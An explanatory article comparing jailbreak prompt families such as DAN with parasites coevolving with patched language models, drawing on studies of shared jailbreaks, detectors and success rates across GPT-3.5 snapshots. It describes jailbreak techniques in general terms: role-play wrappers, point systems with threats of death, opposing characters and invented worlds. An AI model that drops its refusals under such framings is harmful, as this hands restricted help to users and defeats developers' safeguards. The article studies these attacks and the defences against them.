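# Jailbreak prompt families and model patching as host-parasite coevolution

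## What are jailbreak prompts, patches and the Red Queen hypothesis?

A jailbreak prompt is a text that leads a language model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of writing how to continue a text, and a prompt is the text a user gives them. Developers train their models to refuse requests such as writing malware or planning crimes. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, users have written prompts that get round this training, posted them on Reddit, Discord and dedicated websites, and edited one another's versions. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, gathered 15,140 shared prompts from the following year and found 1,405 jailbreaks among them. Developers change their models to stop such prompts, and users write new ones.

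A parasite adapts to its host, the host adapts to the parasite, and the parasite has to adapt again. Biologists call this reciprocal change coevolution, and the best-known idea about it is the Red Queen hypothesis, which the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed in 1973. Data can help settle whether jailbreak prompts and model patches change in the same way, because many of the prompts are dated and some older models are still available for testing.

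### How a model comes to refuse

After its initial training, a language model has no consistent tendency to refuse requests. It continues whatever text it is given, including a request for a phishing email. Safety training teaches it to refuse. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences as a score, and the developer then adjusts the language model in many small steps towards answers that score well. If the raters prefer a refusal to working malware, the model becomes more likely to refuse similar requests. The model learns a tendency rather than a written rule, and the tendency is strongest on requests that resemble the training examples, which is why the wording around a request can matter so much.

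Shen and colleagues tested six models from 2023. The models trained with RLHF resisted forbidden questions asked directly, but resisted the same questions much less inside a jailbreak prompt. Dolly, an open-source model in the same test, gave the forbidden answer about 86 per cent of the time without a jailbreak.

Developers can also run separate filter programs alongside the model. An input filter blocks prompts that look like attacks, and an output filter checks the model's answers before the user sees them. The word safeguard covers both the model's own training and these filters. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) explains that filters are easier to keep up to date. Retraining a leading model is so expensive and slow that its safety training often lags the newest jailbreaks by months, whereas a small classifier (a program that sorts inputs into harmless and malicious)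 can be retrained every week.

Filters let some jailbreaks through and block some harmless requests, which adds to over-refusal, the refusal of requests for no good reason. Because most traffic is harmless, even a low rate of wrongful blocking affects many requests. A filter that wrongly blocks 1 per cent of a million harmless requests turns away 10,000 of them. Any comparison of filters therefore has to hold this rate fixed. At 1 per cent, Piet and colleagues found that PromptGuard, an existing detector, missed 13.1 per cent of the jailbreaks in their collection, while their own continually retrained detector missed 0.2 per cent. Their detector would probably miss more in practice, since they assumed that attackers do not know about it and do not write prompts to evade it. Shen and colleagues found three ready-made filters much less effective. The best lowered the success of jailbreak prompts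 by about nine percentage points and the worst by two.

### The wrapper and the question inside it

Most of the jailbreak prompts that circulate have two parts. Piet and colleagues call them the exploit and the payload; wrapper and forbidden question are plainer names. The wrapper is the text that gets the model to drop its refusal, for example by setting up a role for it to play. The forbidden question is whatever the user wants answered. In their notation a malicious prompt is

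x = e | p,

the wrapper *e* followed by the question *p*. A typical shared wrapper ends in a gap where the user pastes the question and changes nothing else. Wrappers tend to be long: the jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues collected averaged 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), about one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts.

The split explains why people share these texts. A prompt written for one particular question is of little use to anyone else, but a wrapper that works for many forbidden questions on a model, called a universal jailbreak, is useful to everyone who uses that model. Piet and colleagues believe that most jailbreaks in circulation are universal. They offer this as a judgement rather than a count, and their own collection cannot confirm it because they built it out of universal jailbreaks.

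They also used this split to test for jailbreaks. Given a suspicious prompt, their program separates the wrapper from the question, puts the wrapper around several other questions known to be harmful, runs each combination through a model and checks whether the model answers. A merely offensive prompt fails this test because its surrounding text doesn't get the model to answer other harmful questions. The method missed 4.1 per cent of jailbreaks, more than the retrained detector did, but it caught some types that were absent from the detector's training data.

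The comparison with biology focuses on the wrapper, which users pass to one another and edit along the way, while the question changes with each use. A prompt family is a group of wrappers worded so similarly that they probably descend from one another by copying and editing. The most famous is the "Do Anything Now" or DAN family.

### Patches and success rates

A patch is a change a developer makes to a model or its filters that causes existing jailbreaks to fail. The most thorough way is to retrain the model. The developer collects jailbreaks in circulation, pairs them with refusals as the desired answers, and continues safety training on these examples. The result is released as a new version of the model. Developers who sell access to their models often publish these versions as dated snapshots that do not change, so researchers can test last year's prompts on last year's model for as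 long as the developer keeps it running. When a developer moves a chatbot to a newer snapshot, every user gets the patch at once. Some jailbreaks that nobody targeted may also fail after such a move, because the new model differs from the old one in many other ways.

Updating a filter is quicker and does not change the model. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of data from 2023 and found that, without updates, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent over the next nine months. When they instead retrained it weekly on new prompts that it had labelled itself, it missed 0.3 per cent while wrongly blocking only one harmless request in a thousand. Self-labelling worked because the wrappers changed gradually, so each week's prompts were similar enough to the previous week's for the detector to recognise them. It would fail against a completely new type of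 attack.

Outsiders seldom learn which of these methods a developer used. After OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT on 6 November 2023, Shen and colleagues found that about 71 per cent of their jailbreak prompts now worked less than a tenth of the time. They inferred from the drop that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it.

Such inferences rest on the success rate, the share of attempts in which a jailbreak gets the forbidden answer. Suppose a tester puts 20 forbidden questions in one wrapper and asks each five times, because a model's answers vary between runs. If 62 of the 100 attempts produce forbidden content, the success rate is 0.62. The tester also asks each question five times without the wrapper and gets four forbidden answers, a rate of 0.04, so the wrapper accounts for 0.58 of the 0.62. The developer then issues a new snapshot, and the tester repeats the whole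 run. The wrapper's success rate is now 0.07, barely better than asking outright, so the patch has worked against this wrapper.

Two wrappers can have the same success rate but differ in whether retrying helps. A wrapper that always works on ten of twenty questions and never on the other ten scores 0.5, and so does one that works half the time on each question. Retrying doesn't help with the first, but with the second, a user who tries five times will get an answer to any given question about 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5⁵, if the tries are independent).

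The choice of questions also affects the success rate. Across the six models that Shen and colleagues tested, jailbreaks succeeded most often on political lobbying (0.855) and legal opinions (0.794), two of 13 areas they took from OpenAI's usage policy. A question set with many such items will produce higher figures than a set without them. The rate also depends on whether the judge counts a vague or half-wrong answer as a success. Success rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and safer comparisons keep the questions and the judge the same and change only the model or the prompt.

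### The Red Queen hypothesis

*A New Evolutionary Law* (1973), by Leigh Van Valen of the University of Chicago, is mostly about extinction. According to Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen’s “A New Evolutionary Law” (1973)*, several journals rejected the paper, and Van Valen founded his own journal, *Evolutionary Theory*, with the paper as its first article.

He began with records of how long groups of organisms had lasted, some 25,000 of them by the count in Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. For each larger group, such as the ammonites, he treated all the members as if they had started at the same moment and plotted how many were left at each age, using a logarithmic scale for the number. The points tended to fall on straight lines. On that scale a straight line means that the same proportion dies out in every interval of time:

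N(t) = N₀e^(−λt),

where N₀ is the number at the start, N(t) the number left after *t* million years, and λ the extinction rate. Half of the group has gone after ln 2/λ million years. With λ at 0.1 that is about 6.9 million years, and half of the remainder goes in the next 6.9. A genus that has already lasted 20 million years has no better prospects than one that has just appeared.

Van Valen found that a lineage's risk of extinction neither rose nor fell with age. This is surprising because natural selection ought to improve a lineage, and one that has survived for a long time has presumably come through a lot, so one would expect old lineages to be safer. Van Valen had expected the risk to grow with age, according to *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's Hypothesis*. The rate did differ between groups, and early trilobites, for instance, died out about twice as fast as late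 ones. *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2010), an Occam's Typewriter blog post that quotes Van Valen's paper at length, gives his statement of the puzzle, which is that extinction looks random with respect to age and far from random with respect to ecology.

Van Valen argued that a species' environment consists largely of other species, which also evolve. When one species gets better at finding food, its competitors find less. They adapt or die out, and each adaptation makes survival harder for other species. Every species' environment therefore keeps getting worse, at a steady average rate, and earlier adaptations give no lasting protection. He named the hypothesis after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place."

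Van Valen (1980), in *Evolution as a Zero-Sum Game for Energy*, stated the idea more strictly, proposing that any change in one species' fitness is balanced by an equal and opposite net change in the combined fitness of all the species it interacts with. By fitness he meant roughly the amount of food energy a species controls. His example was a forest, where light that one plant absorbs is lost to every other plant. None of this requires a change in climate or geology, so evolution need not stop when physical conditions are stable. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) describes the older view, in which species evolved towards a best form and then more or less stopped until those conditions changed.

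Later work has given the extinction law mixed support. Solé reports that it was questioned early, but that a constant rate still seems consistent with the data for some well-preserved groups, including mammals. Nautilus describes a University of Zurich study of 20,000 fossils of sharks, rays and their relatives, in which the researchers rejected the law for these animals. Van Valen (1979) calculated in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves* that if equally large groups have extinction rates that differ by a factor of less than about three, their combined curve is hard to tell from a straight line, so a straight survivorship curve can include groups with quite different extinction risks. Even where the law holds, a constant rate does not show that other species cause the extinctions. The rival Court Jester model gives the main role to climate and other physical upheavals. Solé thinks the Red Queen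 probably dominates over shorter periods and physical causes over longer ones.

Parasite researchers took up the idea in a narrower form that does not depend on fossil evidence. Van Valen had many interacting species in mind, but these are difficult to model, and later studies mostly dealt with pairs, as *Asymmetry in host and parasitoid diffuse coevolution* notes. *How long do Red Queen dynamics survive under genetic drift?* explains the mechanism. Parasites do best if they can infect the most common type of host. A rare type of host escapes them, so it multiplies. Once it is common, the parasites that can infect it multiply too, and its numbers fall before it can take over. Biologists have used this to explain why so many species reproduce sexually, since mixing the genes of two parents keeps producing rare types. Solé cites the water flea *Daphnia magna* and a bacterium that infects it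 as an example. Biologists also use the name Red Queen for a different pattern, in which each improvement spreads through the whole population and stays until a better one replaces it.

In this proposal, jailbreak prompts correspond to parasites and models to hosts. Users write varied prompts, and other users copy them, often with changes, and keep the ones that work. On JailbreakChat, a website that collected such prompts in 2023, users voted prompts up when they worked and down when they failed, and the most popular appeared at the top of the page. Prompts that stop working lose their users. Meanwhile, developers change their models and filters to resist the prompts in circulation, which leaves an opening for different ones. An unchanged prompt can therefore stop working because the models have changed.

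## How did DAN and other families of jailbreak prompts arise and spread?

The best-documented jailbreaks, the DAN prompts, began to circulate in December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. On r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum for the chatbot's users, people were already showing one another how to make it talk like a teenage "mean girl", and some were making deliberately evil versions. Walker, a 22-year-old student who posted as walkerspider and gave reporters only his first name, wanted a neutral character that ignored the restrictions. He spent about an hour and a half testing the prompt, according to *Breaking ChatGPT* (Getahun, 2023). The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023) reports that his post rose to the top of the forum and other users began copying and changing the prompt. Fortune (2023) explains that users called such prompts jailbreaks after the tricks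 that let iPhone owners install unapproved apps.

Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet trends, dates the first DAN guide to 15 December in its entry *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* and credits a different user, Seabout. The account Walker gave two reporters is probably more reliable, but the disagreement leaves some doubt about who started DAN.

### The numbered versions of DAN

A user called AfSchool posted DAN 2.0 on 16 December to fix problems with the first version. DAN 2.5's creator noticed that certain words in the prompt, such as "inappropriate", tended to make ChatGPT drop the character. DAN 3.0, by David Blunk, followed on 9 January 2023. According to Know Your Meme, the wording grew harsher with each version.

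A user called SessionGloomy posted DAN 5.0 on 4 February. By then, Walker said, users had noticed that asking ChatGPT to pretend to be DAN was no longer enough. The new prompt also gave DAN 35 points, took away four for every refusal and threatened it with death when the points ran out, although users cannot shut ChatGPT down. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told The Washington Post that the model was only producing a plausible reply to a death threat, which was to act afraid and comply.

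DAN 6.0 and SAM ("Simple DAN") both appeared on 7 February, as Vice reported. SAM was only a few lines long. Tangermann mentioned a DAN 7.0 the same day in *Devious Hack Unlocks Deranged Alter Ego of ChatGPT*. Nobody controlled the numbering, so a higher number does not prove that a prompt descends from the one before it. SessionGloomy thought users were using up version numbers too quickly and proposed calling the next one 5.5, according to CNBC's *ChatGPT’s ‘jailbreak’ tries to make the A.I. break its own rules* (2023). Some users dropped the numbers and gave their characters other names, such as PACO, and SessionGloomy later wrote a version called DAN Heavy.

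Not every new version was a response to a patch. SessionGloomy told Getahun that DAN 5.0 was partly a test of "how popular my post would get" compared with other DAN makers' posts. In *Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building*, he told Pero that he wrote DAN Heavy because jailbreaking had gone quiet for a while. DAN 6.0's creator told Vice that he wanted to expose what he saw as the chatbot's political biases. If users share a prompt because it is funny or shocking, its popularity is weak evidence that it gets past current safeguards.

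### Which patches did OpenAI confirm?

Within days of Walker's post, some users found that ChatGPT refused certain questions even in character, and he and others suspected that OpenAI was closing the loophole. OpenAI declined to comment to The Washington Post or Vice. An update in mid-December, around the day of the first DAN guide, made ChatGPT less likely to refuse questions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT update for improved factuality and math skills* (2022). The release notes for 9 and 30 January, as quoted in Windows Central's *ChatGPT just got an update that makes its responses more accurate* (2023), list better factual accuracy, better mathematics and a button to stop an answer midway, and do not mention jailbreaks.

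OpenAI may have patched DAN without announcing it. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, told The Washington Post in December that the company was updating the model every week. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Update Brings Improved Accuracy* (2023) counted the 9 January update as only the second since launch, so ChatGPT probably changed more often than OpenAI announced.

There is little direct evidence of patches against DAN, though. Know Your Meme reports that OpenAI cracked down on jailbreaks around the time of DAN 3.0, but this may only be an inference from that day's update. SessionGloomy wrote that someone, possibly OpenAI, might have weakened DAN 5.0, but that he had not confirmed it. Vice reported on 7 February only that OpenAI appeared to have added filters. OpenAI did acknowledge the general problem in its research paper on GPT-4, the successor model released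 in March 2023. The paper gives a DAN prompt as an example, as BetaNews describes. The first large drop in jailbreak success that Shen and colleagues could measure came with the November 2023 snapshot.

Chance alone would have produced many of the users' complaints. If a wrapper works half the time and 1,000 people each try it three times, about 125 of them will fail all three times (0.5³ = 0.125), and some will report that OpenAI has patched it. CNBC put the forum's membership at nearly 200,000, enough to produce such reports steadily even if the model never changed. Users would have needed to try the same questions many times before and after a suspected patch to tell it from bad luck, and nobody seems to have published such a test of DAN at the time.

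### Did the DAN prompts work?

Several journalists tried DAN 5.0 within days of its release, with mixed results. CNBC's reporters got DAN to praise Donald Trump after plain ChatGPT had refused. They also got it to write a violent haiku, but not a more violent one, and concluded that the jailbreak worked "sporadically at best". Vice's reporter got ChatGPT to play DAN but not to say the worst word DAN knew. In *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt*, Gorrell estimated that twice as many Reddit comments reported failure as success. When he tried the prompt himself, ChatGPT took on the role but would not help him steal candy from a gas station.

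Gorrell also doubted some of the successes. One much-shared answer named North Korea as the most inefficiently managed country, which hardly breaks OpenAI's rules. SessionGloomy admitted that DAN made things up more often than ordinary ChatGPT. Pero reports that DAN Heavy, playing a Russian hacker, produced nonsense that looked like malware. Users who counted such answers as successes made the prompts look more effective than they were.

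The journalists made only a few attempts each, and later evidence suggests that shared jailbreak prompts in general did better. When Shen and colleagues tested 55 of them on a March 2023 snapshot of the model behind ChatGPT, 37 succeeded in more than 80 per cent of attempts. The journalists may have used a different model a month earlier, so the test does not show how well DAN 5.0 worked in its first week.

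### How Shen and colleagues grouped the prompts

The DAN posts that journalists noticed were a small part of that year's jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues collected jailbreaks from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two published datasets. They counted a post as a jailbreak if its author had tagged it as one or had posted it somewhere that collected only jailbreaks. To check these labels, three people independently sorted a sample of 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts, and they agreed almost perfectly.

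Piet and colleagues reused Shen and colleagues' data and confirmed only about 900 of the 2,674 supposed jailbreaks as universal. They discarded 1,036 from the prompt-sharing site FlowGPT alone because these were long role-play stories meant to draw out sexual content, into which nobody could paste an arbitrary question. The two teams had different aims, since such a story does get around a safeguard even if it has only one use. But Shen and colleagues' collection and their families mix reusable wrappers with these single-purpose prompts.

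To find the families, they compared every prompt with every other by edit distance. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. A common way to convert it into a similarity between 0 and 1 is

similarity = 1 − d / max(m, n),

where d is the distance and m and n are the lengths of the two texts. Take the sentences "Water the plants on Monday." and "Water the plants on Monday and Friday." The first has 27 characters, counting spaces and the full stop, and the second has 38. Inserting the 11 characters of " and Friday" turns the first into the second. No shorter route exists, because the lengths differ by 11. The similarity is 1 − 11/38, or about 0.71.

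The 1,405 prompts make 986,310 pairs. Shen and colleagues linked two prompts if their similarity was above 0.5, which kept 0.457 per cent of the pairs, or about 4,500 links. The two sentences about plants, with a similarity of 0.71, would be linked.

The links form a network, and the next step was to find clusters in it. The team used the Louvain algorithm, which starts with every prompt in a group of its own and moves prompts between groups as long as each move raises a score called modularity. It then treats each group as a single point and repeats the process. Modularity measures how many links fall inside groups compared with what chance would produce. If the network has M links, a group with L links inside it, whose members have D link-ends between them, contributes

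L/M − (D/2M)²

and the modularity is the sum over all groups. Six prompts might form two triangles joined by a single link, which makes seven links in all. Treating the triangles as separate groups gives each of them 3/7 − (7/14)², about 0.18, and the total is 0.36. Putting all six prompts into one group gives 7/7 − (14/14)², which is zero, so the algorithm keeps the triangles apart. In the real network the links also carry weights, the similarity scores, but the principle is the same.

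The Louvain algorithm produced 131 families with a modularity of 0.851. Three other algorithms produced between 127 and 140, so the number does not depend much on the choice of algorithm. It could depend much more on the similarity threshold of 0.5, which the team picked after looking at the distribution of similarities. A lower threshold would merge families and a higher one would split them. There is no independent list of true families to check the result against.

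Shen and colleagues then read the 11 largest families, which they had grouped by spelling alone, and named each for what they saw in it. "Basic" contains the early DAN prompts and their close variants. "Advanced" prompts are much longer and combine several tricks. In "Opposite", the model plays two characters, and the second contradicts the first. "Virtualization" places the request inside an invented world.

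### Resemblance and descent

Edit distance also doesn't record the direction of a change. Turning the first sentence about plants into the second takes 11 insertions, and the reverse takes 11 deletions. The distance is 11 either way, so it cannot show whether somebody added "Friday" or cut it. Families built from edit distance are groups of similar texts with no ancestor marked.

Dates are of limited help in tracing where a jailbreak family began. In Shen and colleagues' data, the Basic family begins on 8 January 2023 on a forum called r/ChatGPTPromptGenius, but Know Your Meme dates the first DAN guide to 24 days earlier, on r/ChatGPT. The team's jailbreaks from r/ChatGPT start only in February, so the earliest DAN posts are missing and the first one in the data is presumably a copy. The same could be true of any family, and less famous ones have no press reports to reveal the gap.

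Differences in length also limit the similarity score. Under the formula above, it can never exceed the shorter length divided by the longer, because turning one prompt into the other takes at least as many edits as the difference in length. A prompt less than half as long as its source therefore cannot reach the 0.5 needed for a direct link, even if it was copied entirely from that source. SAM, only a few lines long, would almost certainly have no direct link to the full-length versions of DAN. Basic prompts average 426 tokens and Advanced ones 934, a ratio of 0.46, so typical members of the two families could not link directly however much text they shared. Some of the distance between these families may come from this limit rather than from separate origins.

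Users also borrowed from one family to improve another. Shen and colleagues identified the most typical prompt of the Basic family, the one closest to all the others. Its points system is like that of DAN 5.0, except that the model starts with ten points, loses five for each refusal and gains five for each answer. The first DAN prompt had no points, so someone must have taken SessionGloomy's idea and altered the rules, and this later version became the family's most typical member. The name DAN, or a variant such as BetterDAN, is also among the ten most characteristic terms of five of the 11 largest families.

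A prompt that borrows from two families does not fit on a family tree, because each branch of a tree grows from only one other. Suppose a user takes 60 per cent of a prompt's text from one family and 40 per cent from another. Edit distance would place the prompt in the first family, at a similarity of roughly 0.6, but would not link it to the second, at roughly 0.4, so the classification would leave out the second parent. Scholars who trace how medieval manuscripts were copied have the same difficulty when a scribe used two copies at once. One way around it is to trace each component separately, for instance the points system, by its earliest dated appearance and by any spelling mistakes that several copies share.

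### How the families spread

About nine in ten of the families have fewer than nine prompts. On average, each of these small families appeared on two of the 14 sources, came from two user accounts and lasted 42 days from first to last sighting. The 11 largest families averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that users pass on prompts that work, which produces variants and keeps a family going, while prompts that nobody passes on soon disappear.

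That may be right, but larger families would look longer-lived even if their prompts appeared at random, simply because people posted more of them. If n sightings fall at random within a year, the expected time between the first and the last is (n − 1)/(n + 1) of the year, or about 122 days for two sightings and 341 for 30. The calculation overstates the lifespans of both groups, so the posts were not spread evenly over the year, but it does show that the gap between 42 and 208 days does not measure how well the prompts worked. The end of the collection in December 2023 also cut some lifespans short. The two largest families to appear after May 2023, "Exception" and "Narrative", were still active when it ended.

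Effectiveness explains at most part of the difference. On the March 2023 snapshot, prompts from the large families succeeded in 68.5 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 64.4 per cent for a random sample of 129 other prompts. Prompts that succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time were more common in the large families (15 out of 55) than in the sample (16 out of 129). Still, hardly anyone copied the 16 from the sample, though they worked about as well as any jailbreak in circulation. Perhaps few people saw them, since a post on a small Discord server has a much smaller audience than one at the top of r/ChatGPT.

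Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. The Basic family took about a month to spread from its first recorded forum to other Reddit forums and Discord. That family's recorded starting date is known to be off by 24 days, about as long as the average lag, so the 23-day figure is uncertain. The order of platforms is more believable, since users had good reason to post a new prompt where others could comment on it.

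Families that began on Discord spread more slowly. "Anarchy" took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. In the comments, Shen and colleagues found members asking one another not to post the prompts publicly, for fear of detection. A prompt that few people know about may escape patches for longer, and these users seem to have understood that. Their secrecy also makes such prompts appear newer in public data than they are.

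Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62 per cent of each month's new jailbreaks. From September, at least 75 per cent came from websites such as FlowGPT, where users could package a prompt and a model together as a service. The Exception and Narrative families appeared only on FlowGPT. Part of the shift to websites is probably a rise in sexual role-play rather than a migration of reusable wrappers, since Piet and colleagues removed many role-play stories from FlowGPT's prompts. FlowGPT asked users to name the model each prompt was for, and about 90 per cent of its jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5 and under 3 per cent for GPT-4.

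Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 shared only one. Another 28 accounts refined and posted jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. That makes about 250 prompts, nearly a fifth of the collection if none of them overlapped. One person can hold several accounts, so fewer than 28 people may have written them. The busiest account, on Discord, shared 36 prompts on three servers between February and October 2023 and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and to Bard, Google's chatbot.

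### A model of copying built from votes

These figures show where prompts appeared but not how many people used each one. Only the companies that run the chatbots know that, and they do not release their users' conversations. Piet and colleagues tried to estimate usage from JailbreakChat, the website where users voted on jailbreaks. They used 188 copies of the site, saved by the Internet Archive between February and December 2023, to recover the votes for 76 wrappers over time. For days with no copy, they drew a straight line between the nearest two counts. They counted a wrapper as present only from the day it received the most net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), which they took as when it went viral.

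They then assumed two kinds of user. Novices want something that works and tend to come across the best-known wrappers, so they pick a wrapper with probability proportional to its net votes, or zero if the total is negative. Experienced users follow the latest talk, so they pick a wrapper with probability proportional to how fast its net votes are rising, or zero if the total is falling. The team drew ten jailbreaks for each day, each equally likely to come from either kind of user.

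Suppose the site lists three wrappers:

| Wrapper | Net votes | Gain per day | Novice's choice | Experienced user's choice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 1 | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| B | 300 | 2 | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| C | 100 | 7 | 10% | 70% | 40% |

In the model, Wrapper C is the most used even though it has the fewest votes. Old favourites keep a large share for a long time, while new wrappers can rise quickly, roughly as one would expect of fashions.

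These are assumptions that no one has checked against real use. Piet and colleagues describe their model as simplified, and their data don't show that the share of novices is one half or that people choose in proportion to votes. Votes also build up over time. Users could change a vote after a wrapper stopped working, but many probably never returned to the page. If so, a patched wrapper would stay near the top, and the model would keep assigning novices to it.

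The assumption also affects the results. Of the roughly 3,900 jailbreaks in the team's dataset, 3,000 come from this procedure, and all of those use the same 76 wrappers. Because the counts build up over months and follow straight lines between snapshots, they usually change smoothly. The team found that jailbreaks changed slowly enough for a detector to keep up by labelling its own training data, but this finding depends partly on how they built the dataset. A real attack might go from unknown to dominant in a day, as DAN 5.0 nearly did, but the model spreads such a jump over all the days between two archived copies.

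### What became of the forums and websites

JailbreakChat is no longer maintained, but archived copies preserve its record of votes. Shen and colleagues report that it stopped updating after May 2023, while Piet and colleagues report that someone maintained it until 2024. Perhaps users kept voting after people stopped adding prompts. Piet and colleagues do describe their wrappers as first appearing throughout 2023, but they date each one by its peak day, so a wrapper from the spring could count as new in the autumn.

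Shen and colleagues also reported their findings to FlowGPT, whose security team began an investigation. On Reddit, the forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues collected their data, and more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). RoboRhythms' blog post *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement* attributes the ban to one of Reddit's site-wide rules. PiunikaWeb adds that X was changing its own rules at the same time to make jailbreaking punishable.

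The bans make it harder to repeat Shen and colleagues' study for later years, because much of their material came from public, dated posts. People can still share jailbreaks on private servers, where outsiders would see the prompts late or not at all. Developers may also take longer to find new jailbreaks there, if the slow spread of the Anarchy prompts is any guide.

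## What happens to circulating jailbreaks when developers patch a model?

A shared jailbreak can work unchanged through one new version of a model and fail almost completely on the next. Shen and colleagues found this when they ran one set of prompts on three dated snapshots of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023. They chose 55 prompts by taking the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two random prompts from each of the 11 largest families. They put 390 forbidden questions into each prompt and asked every question five times. They also tested 129 prompts from smaller families and asked the questions without a jailbreak prompt.

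| Snapshot (2023) | Bare questions | Large families, mean | Large families, best prompt | Smaller families, mean | Smaller families, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 | 0.644 | 1.000 |
| 13 June | 0.413 | 0.671 | 0.997 | 0.614 | 1.000 |
| 6 November | 0.416 | 0.103 | 0.477 | 0.162 | 0.867 |

The June snapshot made almost no difference, although Shen and colleagues list it among the releases with better security features. Prompts could therefore stay useful for a long time. Five of the tested prompts worked more than 95 per cent of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days. The November snapshot cut the mean success rate for the large families from 0.671 to 0.103.

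### What the November snapshot recognised

All three snapshots of GPT-3.5 answered about 41 per cent of the bare questions. The figure is high because the question set mixes subjects the model refused with subjects it hardly refused. In March it answered 97 per cent of the questions about political lobbying and under 1 per cent of those about fraud. Since the overall rate did not fall, OpenAI had not made the model noticeably stricter about the questions themselves, and the change had to do with the jailbreak prompts wrapped around them.

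The new model was less likely to answer a question wrapped in a typical jailbreak than a bare question. The success rate for wrapped questions fell to 0.103, compared with 0.416 for bare ones. If the model had learned to disregard the wrapper and judge the question inside it, the two rates should have been similar, so something in the jailbreak's text must have been causing refusals.

Shen and colleagues found more direct evidence when they put harmless questions, such as 1 + 1, into the prompts that had stopped working. The November snapshot refused these too. Since the questions were harmless, the surrounding words must have triggered the refusals. Rewording the prompts made them partly effective again, as one would expect if the safeguard depended on the wording.

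Safety training alone could produce this behaviour. When a developer trains a model on collected jailbreaks paired with refusals, every example containing the wrapper gets a refusal, whatever question follows, so the model learns to associate the wrapper with refusing. A separate filter that blocks familiar prompts before they reach the model would look the same from outside, so Shen and colleagues' tests cannot show which kind of safeguard OpenAI used.

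Refusing sums inside a DAN prompt inconveniences few users, since hardly anyone asks for sums that way. A broader version of the same safeguard could inconvenience more. When Shen and colleagues mapped all their prompts by meaning, most jailbreaks lay close to ordinary prompts that ask the model to play a character in a game or story. A safeguard loose enough to catch every rewording of a role-play jailbreak would probably also refuse some ordinary role-play, while one that strictly matches wording would miss the rewordings.

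The smaller families kept more of their success in November than the large ones did, although they had done slightly worse on both earlier snapshots. Three of their 129 prompts, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT, still worked more than 80 per cent of the time, while none of the 55 prompts from the large families did. A safeguard built from the most widely copied prompts would have this effect, but the lack of survivors among the 55 is weak evidence for it. If 3 prompts in 129 survive regardless of family size, a sample of 55 will contain no survivor about 27 per cent of the time ((126/129)⁵⁵ ≈ 0.27). The gap between the means, 0.162 for the smaller families and 0.103 for the large ones, is also small next to the drop in both groups.

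Families can also die out for reasons other than a patch. Six of the 11 largest were last recorded before 6 November, including the Basic family, which contains the early DAN prompts and was last seen on 11 October. Shen and colleagues suggest that continued patching may have stopped it. The November snapshot came too late to be the cause, and the June one barely affected these prompts. OpenAI may have changed the live chatbot between snapshots, or users may have lost interest or moved on to the FlowGPT prompts that were replacing the older ones that autumn.

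The averages pool prompts from the whole year, so the March snapshot was tested on many prompts that users wrote long after its release. The year's jailbreaks as a group failed in November, but the published figures do not separate old prompts from new ones, so the newest ones may have failed less.

### Retests in 2024 and 2026

When developers release a patched snapshot, not everyone starts using it. Software developers who request "GPT-3.5" from OpenAI without specifying a date get whichever snapshot OpenAI has made the default. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), later published under the name JailbreakRadar, reports that the default remained the June 2023 snapshot until 16 February 2024. Software that relied on the default therefore remained exposed to the old jailbreaks for 102 days after the November snapshot came out.

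Chu and colleagues were retesting jailbreaks every two weeks when, on 16 February, the default version of GPT-3.5 changed from the June snapshot to one from January 2024. They used 160 forbidden questions and several kinds of attack, including three of the prompts with the most votes on JailbreakChat and some automated methods, in which a program keeps rewriting a prompt until it works. After the change, the success of every method except one began to fall, and the handwritten prompts lost most of their effect. But three automated methods stayed fairly stable. Because such methods can search for new wording, a safeguard that recognises old wording should work less well against them.

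GPT-4 served as an accidental control because the team retested it on the same schedule while its default stayed on the June 2023 snapshot. Its jailbreak success rates hardly changed, apart from minor declines for two methods. This makes it much more likely that the change of snapshot caused the drop on GPT-3.5, rather than a fault in the testing or a gradual change in how OpenAI ran its models.

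Chu and colleagues saw small fluctuations on both models even when the snapshot had not changed, and they suspected that OpenAI was making minor unannounced updates. That may be right, but small movements from one fortnight to the next could also be ordinary variation, since the margins they give for individual methods on GPT-4 are mostly between two and six percentage points.

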